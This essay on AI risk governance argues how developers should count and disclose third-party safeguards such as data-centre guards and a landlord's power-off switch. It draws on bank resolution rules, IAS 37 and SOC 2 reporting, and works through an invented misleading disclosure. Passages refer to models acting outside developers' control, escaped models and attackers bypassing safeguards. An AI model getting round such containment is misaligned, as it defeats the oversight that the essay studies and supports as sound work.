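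A bank's plan may not rely on "extraordinary support by the United States or any other government" to prevent the bank's failure. The plan must also allow for the bank failing in a severely adverse economy. The bank's board must approve the plan, and regulators can demand information and access to staff to judge whether it is credible.

A bank has to show that its plan would work without a government rescue, even though the government might well provide one. This is probably because officials are free to refuse a rescue and because a bank that expected one would prepare less carefully.

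A developer could adopt both assumptions by asking whether its risk would be acceptable if no landlord or government stepped in and the emergency came at a bad moment, such as when its suppliers were under attack themselves. The second assumption gets less attention but may be just as useful, because it makes the developer estimate a supplier's help under the conditions in which both are most likely to fail.

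The comparison with banks is imperfect in two ways. A bank's plan covers what happens after it fails, when a court can divide up its remaining assets. No similar process exists for an escaped model or a released pathogen, so a developer has to show beforehand that the disaster is unlikely. A bank rescue also mostly moves losses from creditors to taxpayers, while a successful emergency stop prevents the harm. Leaving the stop out of a safety margin therefore discards more useful information than leaving a rescue out of a bank's plan.

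The ban covers only extraordinary government support (and, for foreign banks, certain actions abroad), so it doesn't prevent a bank from relying on an ordinary contract with a computer supplier. It is a good precedent for leaving a rescue that someone may choose not to attempt out of a safety margin, but it offers little support for leaving out guards whom the developer pays to work every day.

### A possible asset stays out of the total

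Accountants have a more finely graded rule. The IFRS Foundation's *International Accounting Standard 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets*, usually called IAS 37, defines a contingent asset as a possible asset that depends on uncertain future events "not wholly within the control of the entity". An example is money that a company may win in a lawsuit. What the company does in its accounts depends on how likely the money is:

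| Likelihood of receiving the money | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | Records it as an asset |
| More likely than not | Describes it in the notes, with an estimate where practicable, but leaves it out of the total |
| Less likely | Need not mention it |

The company must keep reviewing which row applies, and its notes should not give a misleading impression of how likely the money is.

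IAS 37 treats an expected reimbursement in a similar way. Suppose a company must pay to clean up a polluted site and expects its insurer to cover the bill. If the company would still owe the money without the insurer's payment, it must show the full liability on its balance sheet. It may record the insurer's payment as a separate asset only when that payment is virtually certain. By analogy, a developer would state the full risk that remains after its own safeguards and list the outside protection separately.

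The committee that interprets the standard has also been cautious about public promises. In March 2024, it considered a manufacturer that had publicly pledged to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 60%, and concluded that making the pledge did not in itself create a present obligation. The decision concerns the accounts of the company making the promise, whereas a developer receives the promise. Still, if a company need not yet record an obligation for its own public statement, a developer hoping to benefit from such a statement should be slow to record an asset.

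The standard as it stands would not work for safety because "virtually certain" is too strict. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 sophisticated attackers could get past models' safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. A developer that counted only virtually certain protection could hardly count its own filters. One reason to be more lenient with those filters is that the developer can test and repair them quickly, but this is a difference of degree, since some suppliers allow inspections and repair faults quickly, and some developers neglect their own equipment.

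The bottom row is too lenient. The hypothetical emergency stop prevents 24% of the harm, well short of "more likely than not", so a developer following IAS 37 could leave it out. Readers of a risk report would want to know about a weak safeguard, especially if the developer had been less strict about something else because of it.

### Nothing, a discount, or a separate line

The simplest policy is to count nothing that an outsider provides. Its main attraction is that it keeps pressure on developers to protect the public themselves. In the example, a developer with a risk of 1.0 in 1,000 could spend heavily on better safeguards and reduce that risk to 0.5. Or it could sign a cheap contract for an emergency stop, announce a risk of 0.2 and spend nothing more. The real risk would then be 0.76, so counting the stop at its advertised value would leave the public worse off than ignoring it.

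But a developer that ignores real protection also misstates its risk. IAS 37, an accounting standard, states that uncertainty does not justify "a deliberate overstatement of liabilities". If it ignored outside protection, a developer that rents its machines would have to estimate the risk of theft as if the data centre had no guards, and the estimate would be useless. It would also get no credit for choosing a careful operator over a careless one.

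Counting outside protection at a discount avoids that problem. The developer applies the formula with cautious inputs and updates them as it learns more. This seems right for guards, isolated test networks and staff vetting, because inspections and surprise tests can show how well they work. But the EU Code already requires a safety margin that allows for failing safeguards, and a developer that used cautious inputs and then widened its margin for the same uncertainty would overstate the risk. The developer should state which of the two adjustments it has made.

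The discount for an emergency stop depends on numbers that nobody knows, and the developer chooses them. This matters most when the risk is close to the limit. Suppose the risk after the developer's own safeguards is 0.6 in 1,000 and the limit is still 0.5 in 1,000. With the earlier inputs, the stop lowers the risk to 0.456 in 1,000, and the developer may go ahead. If the chance that the owner acts is 0.4 instead of 0.6, the risk is 0.504 in 1,000, and the developer may not go ahead. No one can tell which chance is right when the owner has never faced the decision, and a developer eager to release a model will be inclined to believe the higher one.

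The remaining option is to report such protection outside the margin. The developer would have to meet the limit without counting the stop, and would then describe the stop separately with a rough estimate of its value. Here it would publish 0.6 as the figure to compare with the limit and about 0.46 as its estimate with the stop included.

This could delay a model whose true risk is acceptable, which would be a real loss, particularly if the model would help doctors or defend hospitals against hackers. But the developer can avoid the delay by cutting its own risk by a sixth, from 0.6 to 0.5, and the emergency stop would then reduce the risk further. Some developers might also stop paying for outside protection that earned them no credit, although the second figure would still be public, and a regulator could require an emergency stop without letting anyone count it.

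A mixed rule therefore looks best. Developers would count everyday services that meet all six conditions, at a cautious value, and report emergency powers and offers of help separately, without counting them toward the margin. This would keep the estimate of theft realistic without letting a company claim a margin based on an untested promise.

Some commitments could move from one group to the other. Suppose an incident-response company had a contractual duty to start work within an hour, and had done so in all 29 unannounced drills. If real emergencies resembled the drills, the developer could be about 95% confident that the company would respond on time at least 90% of the time. The drills would be good evidence that help would arrive, but not that it would work against a model the responders had never seen.

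## What would an honest disclosure contain?

A risk report should state which protections other organisations run, what those organisations have agreed to do, and how much the risk would rise if they stopped. No framework or law described so far calls for all of this in one place. Accountants have long dealt with a similar problem. Companies that run computer systems for others often subcontract part of the work, and their customers want to know who is protecting the data.

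### How service companies report on subcontractors

A company that hosts other firms' data can hire an independent auditor to examine its controls, the procedures and equipment that keep the service secure. It shares the results with customers in a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, which contains the company's description of its system, its managers' statement that the controls work, and the auditor's opinion. The fuller "type 2" version covers a period, such as six months, and lists the auditor's tests and their results. Companies write the description to meet the benchmarks in *2018 SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2018) from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body.

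Only some subcontractors matter. *Subservice organizations role and impact on SOC report*, by the accounting firm Schneider Downs, quotes the official guide's term for these, "subservice organizations", which are vendors whose controls are necessary in combination with the company's own. A data-centre owner that guards a developer's model weights would fit that description, but a firm that supplies the developer's office furniture would not.

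The company can present such a subcontractor in two ways. The PCAOB, the American regulator of public companies' auditors, explains both in *AI 18* ("AI" here stands for "auditing interpretation"). It covers reports used in financial audits, but SOC 2 offers the same choice.

Under the inclusive method, the company describes the subcontractor's controls alongside its own, makes clear which are whose, and has the auditor examine both. Under the carve-out method, it leaves the subcontractor's controls out of both the description and the audit, and must disclose that it has done so.

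With either method, the company has to explain what the subcontractor does in enough detail for customers' auditors to see why it matters, but it does not ordinarily have to name the subcontractor. If a company hides a significant subcontractor altogether, the auditor may have to issue a qualified opinion, which approves the description with a stated exception, or an adverse one, which rejects it. An AI developer that leaves a supplier out of its risk report faces no comparable consequence.

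ANS Group's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2023) is a typical carve-out. ANS, a hosting company, ran the audited service on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Its managers listed the types of controls they assumed Microsoft had, but not Microsoft's actual controls. The auditor did not examine Microsoft's controls. It concluded that ANS's own controls had worked well enough to meet its security commitments from February to July 2023, provided that the assumed controls at Microsoft, and some at ANS's customers, had also worked.

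That "if" is easy to skip. Leaving the customers aside, the chance that the whole service was secure is

P(ANS's controls work) × P(Microsoft's controls work, given that ANS's do).

The auditor's opinion covers only the left-hand term. If that term were 99% and the right-hand term 90% (invented figures), the service would be secure about 89% of the time. For the right-hand term, a customer has to look for Microsoft's own audit report.

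The company's description should also cover how it monitors the subcontractor, and the auditor judges whether that monitoring is adequate, according to Schneider Downs' *How subservice organizations are presented in SOC reports*. The audit firm Schellman advises companies considering a carve-out to ask whether the subcontractor has a clean audit report of its own and whether its auditor found any failures that would affect them.

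### What carries over to AI, and what doesn't

The most useful part of a SOC report to copy is its written list of assumptions. Anthropic's February list of ten controls on its model weights, for example, included no guards or locks at data centres. A SOC-style report would also have needed to tell readers which safeguards Anthropic left to others, in a list beginning with something like "Anthropic assumes that the owners of these buildings control who enters them".

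An AI developer could make a similar list of the controls it assumes its customers operate, as ANS does in its report. For example, a developer that exempts a trusted laboratory from its filters is assuming that the laboratory protects its own passwords.

The accountants also separate plans from measures already in place. Under the PCAOB's interpretation, a company that intends to improve its disaster recovery may describe the plan in a section headed as other information, and the auditor then states that it has no opinion on that section. Digital Realty, which owns data centres, used such a section in its SOC 2 report for managers' responses to failed tests and for additional services it offers. Risk reports often mix plans with existing measures, and a simple heading would help separate them.

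An honest disclosure would also report failures. Plante Moran's *AICPA releases new guidelines for SOC 2 reports* (2019) explains that since the end of 2018 companies have had to disclose certain incidents, along with their main commitments to customers. When an auditor's tests find relevant failures, the PCAOB asks for the sample size and the number and nature of the failures, so "tested successfully" would not be enough.

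In other respects SOC 2 is a poor fit. It measures a company against its own commitments and doesn't estimate the remaining risk to everyone else. A company that promised its customers very little could presumably get a clean opinion. An AI developer has to say how large the remaining risk is, so it also has to say how much of the risk reduction comes from safeguards run by others.

The intended readers differ too. ANS's auditor restricted its report to customers, business partners, regulators and others who understand the system, but people harmed by a stolen AI model would have no way to ask for the supplier's audit report. A related examination, SOC for Cybersecurity, is closer to what the public needs. According to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), managers are responsible for every control in their security programme, whoever performs it, and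 the description must cover them all. The examination allows no carve-out, and the report is normally suitable for general readers.

SOC-type reports also cover past periods. Under the PCAOB's interpretation, an auditor who finds that a company has no disaster plans need not report this if the system worked properly during the period examined. This limits the reports' use to a developer whose landlord is about to leave, because the next month matters more to that developer than the past six.

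### Nine items

The following list combines ideas from the SOC reports, the EU Code's duty to list conditions for failure, and the ways outside protection went wrong in 2026. No source proposes this list for AI.

| What to disclose | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Who provides the safeguard, and what they do | A dependence that nobody mentions can't be questioned. The type of organisation may be enough in public |
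| Which risk it addresses, and which it doesn't | A switch in one building does nothing about stolen weights running in another |
| Whether the provider has a right or a duty to act | Nobody can hold a provider to a right that it chooses not to use |
| What triggers it, and how the provider would know | "Harm to humanity" means whatever the person at the switch thinks it means |
| Who can end it, and with how much notice | Notice is only useful if it is longer than the time needed to find a replacement |
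| The provider's conflicts of interest | A landlord may be a competitor, or may depend on the developer's rent |
| When somebody last tested it, how, and what failed | An announced test of a switch is weak evidence about a real emergency |
| Residual risk with and without it | Otherwise two developers with the same total look equally safe |
| What the developer will do if it lapses | A developer without a plan will have to improvise while the risk is higher |

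Residual risk figures can understate a developer's reliance on outside safeguards when one safeguard can largely make up for the loss of another. Suppose a developer's own measures leave a risk of 1.0 in 1,000 a year. Either of two suppliers alone would reduce it to 0.4, and both together would reduce it to 0.35 (again, the numbers are invented). If the developer removes one supplier at a time from its calculation, the risk rises only from 0.35 to 0.4, so neither supplier seems to matter much. Removing both raises it to 1.0. A developer should therefore also publish the figure with every outside safeguard removed at once.

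Many developers will not have numbers they trust, but they can use words or a range instead, provided they use the same scale for both estimates. "Low with the supplier's guards, moderate without them" would be more informative than a single rating of "low".

The last item should be an action with a deadline, such as "Merrow will move the weights or stop running the model before the guards leave." An outsider can check whether Merrow did this, whereas "Merrow will reassess its position" commits the company only to a discussion. The action may be modest if the developer never counted the safeguard in its margin, but it should still include telling people that the safeguard has gone.

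### An honest entry and a misleading one

Merrow Labs is an invented developer that rents machines from an invented supplier, Tolland Hosting. Tolland can switch the machines off. An honest entry in Merrow's risk report might look like this:

| Item | Entry, as of 1 March |
|---|---|
| Provider and function | Tolland Hosting owns one of the two data centres where Merrow's models run. It can cut power to Merrow's servers there |
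| Risk addressed | A model acting outside Merrow's control on Tolland's machines. The stop does not affect the other data centre or stolen copies |
| Right or duty | A right. Tolland has no duty to use it |
| Trigger | A request from Merrow, or Tolland's own judgement that a model is causing serious injury or widespread damage to computers. Tolland cannot read what the models write |
| Ending | Either company can leave on 60 days' notice. Merrow would need about 120 days to arrange a similar stop elsewhere |
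| Conflicts | Merrow pays about 30% of Tolland's revenue |
| Last test | 14 January, announced in advance, on one rack of servers. The power was off 11 minutes after Merrow's call. Nobody has tested whether Tolland would act without a call |
| Residual risk | 0.40 in 1,000 a year without the stop, and between 0.30 and 0.40 with it. Merrow's limit is 0.50, and it does not count the stop in its margin |
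| If it lapses | Merrow will announce the loss within five days and move its riskiest tests to the other data centre before the stop ends |
| Planned, not in place | An alarm to warn Tolland's staff of unusually large outgoing transfers |

It is not a flattering entry. The stop may achieve nothing, and Merrow admits as much. Here is how a less scrupulous version might present the same facts:

> Tolland Hosting will shut down Merrow's models if they threaten the public, and its network alarm alerts staff to suspicious transfers. Outside containment adds another layer of defence. In January, Tolland cut the power within 11 minutes. These protections reduce Merrow's estimated risk to 0.23 in 1,000 a year, less than half its limit.

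This is shorter and more reassuring, and it has four serious faults.

- **A right presented as a promise.** Tolland *may* shut the models down. "Will" turns its option into a commitment that it never made.
- **A plan presented as a measure in place.** The network alarm does not exist yet.
- **One safeguard counted twice.** "Outside containment" is Tolland's power switch under another name. Merrow has taken the most favourable estimate, a 25% reduction, and applied it twice: 0.40 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.225. Applied once, it gives 0.30.
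- **A failure condition left out.** Tolland can leave on 60 days' notice, and a replacement takes 120. For 60 days there might be no stop at all.

The sentence about the January test is accurate but misleading. Merrow told Tolland when to act, so the test showed only that the switch worked and that someone answered the phone. It provided no evidence that Tolland would notice a dangerous model or choose to stop it.

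The double counting would be the hardest fault for an outsider to spot. A reader could ask Tolland whether it had promised anything or whether the alarm was running, but the two "layers" look separate unless Merrow identifies who operates each one. Double counting could also easily happen by accident, for example if a security team listed the switch under physical controls and an incident team listed it again under containment. Giving each provider a single entry that lists all its functions would prevent most such mistakes.

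The stated margin is 0.10 in the honest version and 0.27 in the misleading one. Merrow could run its models under either, since even 0.40 is within the limit. The misleading version would do harm later, when Merrow wanted to release a riskier model and the disclosure showed plenty of room under the limit.

### Reasons to keep quiet

Developers have some good reasons not to publish all nine items. Suppliers often insist on confidentiality, and Anthropic lists contractual obligations to third parties among its possible grounds for redaction. But most of the items can be disclosed without naming the supplier. The PCAOB's compromise works well here: a company always explains the subcontractor's function but names it only if its identity would be relevant to customers. A developer can also ask for a contract clause that lets it disclose the basic terms. Suppliers evidently accept some publicity,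 because the notice period in the deal between SpaceX and Anthropic appeared in both companies' share-offering documents.

Readers will sometimes guess who an unnamed supplier is, for example when only a handful of companies could supply a cluster of 200,000 chips. That is a reason to redact less, because there is little left to protect.

The security objection is stronger. Several of the nine items describe weaknesses, and a thief could learn from Merrow's entry that Tolland has no alarm for large transfers. Knowing when the guards will leave would also help a thief a good deal, though the length of a notice period would be of little use. Merrow could reasonably leave the missing alarm out of the public version until Tolland installs one. In the meantime the public would bear a risk it doesn't know about, so somebody outside the company ought to know at once.

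Some developers already disclose in layers. Samadi (2026), in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, notes that Google DeepMind publishes model cards and reports but reserves some disclosures for governments or other organisations when a serious risk to the public has not been reduced. Samadi describes OpenAI's public documents as a compressed version of a longer internal file, so a reader may see the outcome without the evidence that led to it. This is acceptable if someone independent has read the full file.

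For third-party safeguards, the layers might look like this (another synthesis):

| Reader | What they would see |
|---|---|
| The public | The type of supplier and its function, whether it has a right or a duty, the notice period, a short account of the latest test, the risk with and without all outside safeguards, and a note of every redaction |
| Regulators | Also names, locations, triggers, figures for each safeguard, and immediate notice when one lapses |
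| Outside reviewers | Also the contracts, test records and calculations |

A developer that redacts an entry has to disclose that something is missing and whether it could affect the conclusion. Merrow could write, "This entry omits the supplier's name and the trigger. Merrow does not count this safeguard in its margin." A thief would learn almost nothing from this note. If a developer does count the safeguard, outside reviewers should read the full entry and publish their view of whether the redaction hides a problem.

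Each extra copy of the full file increases the risk of theft, though. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues suggest that a few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also propose sending the full audit report to the board, executives and in some cases regulators, and a summary or redacted version to others.

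Honest disclosure can also cost money. A customer might choose a rival that discloses nothing over Merrow, though the rival may depend on its landlord even more. And if Tolland learned how much risk its guards removed, it could charge more for them. Publishing only the combined figure for all suppliers would weaken Tolland's bargaining position. The disadvantage against silent rivals goes away only if every developer has to answer the same questions. This is a decent argument for a common rule, but not a good reason to withhold disclosure until one exists.

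A disclosure with nine items for each of ten suppliers would have 90 boxes, and few people would read them all. To shorten it, a developer could write full entries only for suppliers it counts in its margin and those whose loss would use up, say, a tenth or more of that margin, and give the rest one line each. The threshold should apply to each supplier as a whole, so that a developer can't split a large dependence into several small ones and describe none of them properly. Even all 90 boxes would probably take up only about three pages, which is a reasonable length for a document about possible catastrophes.

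### Who could check the entry?

Merrow's misleading version would go unchallenged until somebody compared it with the contract. Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to do this checking. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their practices against relevant standards, using "deep, secure access to non-public information". They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

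The right-hand column below applies the levels to Merrow and is an inference.

| Level | Access and confidence | What it might establish about Tolland's stop |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, the best of current practice | Auditors depend heavily on what the company provides | Whether the entry agrees with the documents that Merrow hands over |
| AAL-2, a near-term goal for the leading developers | More non-public information, less trust in the company's statements, and a wider view of its risks | Whether the contract, accounts and staff interviews support the entry |
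| AAL-3, not yet feasible | Deeper access to systems, hardware and governance, with fewer assumptions | Whether records from the machines agree with Merrow's account of where its models run |
| AAL-4, not yet feasible | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Whether Merrow has concealed a side agreement with Tolland |

The researchers recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI generally. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at that level, so AAL-1 is demanding by present standards but already possible. AAL-2 would be much more useful for third-party safeguards, because an auditor who relied on Merrow's own summary of the contract might never see the word "may".

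Even AAL-4 would rule out deception only by the company under audit, which is Merrow. If Tolland had dismissed its night staff and told nobody, Merrow could have kept complete and honest records, and the entry would still be wrong.

### Would auditors reach the suppliers?

Brundage and colleagues give auditors good reasons to look beyond the developer's offices. They say an audit has to cover three things: computing hardware, models and systems, and governance. Access to the hardware, they point out, could be a weak link in protecting the weights. They also warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about one component but wrong about the company. For example, a developer may run a well-defended public service but keep its weights somewhere much less secure. An auditor who examined Merrow's filters and ignored Tolland's building could make this mistake.

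Getting in is another matter. The kinds of access the researchers list in their summary include model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing, governance records and staff interviews. A developer can grant most of this by itself. It can't open a landlord's door, and the summary does not settle who would. (Illinois's compulsory audits, due to begin in 2028, leave much the same gap.)

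Under the PCAOB's text, if an auditor needs to examine a subcontractor, the company that hired the auditor makes the arrangements. Because the subcontractor is generally not the auditor's client, the auditor should consider whether it will be able to get the evidence it needs. Merrow would therefore have to put a right of inspection into its contract with Tolland, preferably before coming to depend on the building.

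Tolland would probably agree, since Merrow provides nearly a third of its revenue. Amazon or Microsoft would be less likely to let every tenant's auditor visit its data centres, and so many visitors would create security problems. One auditor could examine such a supplier on behalf of all its tenants, much as cloud companies already share a single SOC report with many customers. The auditor would need to look for the threats that concern AI developers, including theft ordered by the supplier's own managers, which an ordinary security audit might not consider.

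The two accounting methods also suggest a rule for safety margins. If a developer wants to count a supplier's safeguard toward its margin, the developer's auditor should examine the supplier's controls or read a recent report by an auditor who has. If the auditor excludes those controls from the audit, the developer should exclude the safeguard from its margin. A conclusion that holds only "if the supplier's controls worked" is too weak to support a claim that a catastrophe is unlikely. Under this rule, some effective safeguards would go uncounted, at least until their suppliers let an auditor examine them.

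An auditor with access to both companies could confirm most of Merrow's entry fairly quickly. The contract would show what each company may do and how it can leave. Accounts would show how much Tolland depends on Merrow financially, and an unannounced drill would be better evidence than the January test. The estimate of residual risk would take longer to check, because the auditor would have to judge Merrow's reasoning as well as its arithmetic. The auditor could not tell from any document whether Tolland would switch off its largest customer.

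The findings would also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. In Merrow's case, one assumption would be that Tolland has not given notice. If Tolland gave notice, the auditor's finding about the stop would lapse that day, 60 days before the stop itself. The contract could require Tolland to send the auditor a copy of the notice, so that the auditor wouldn't depend on Merrow to pass it on.
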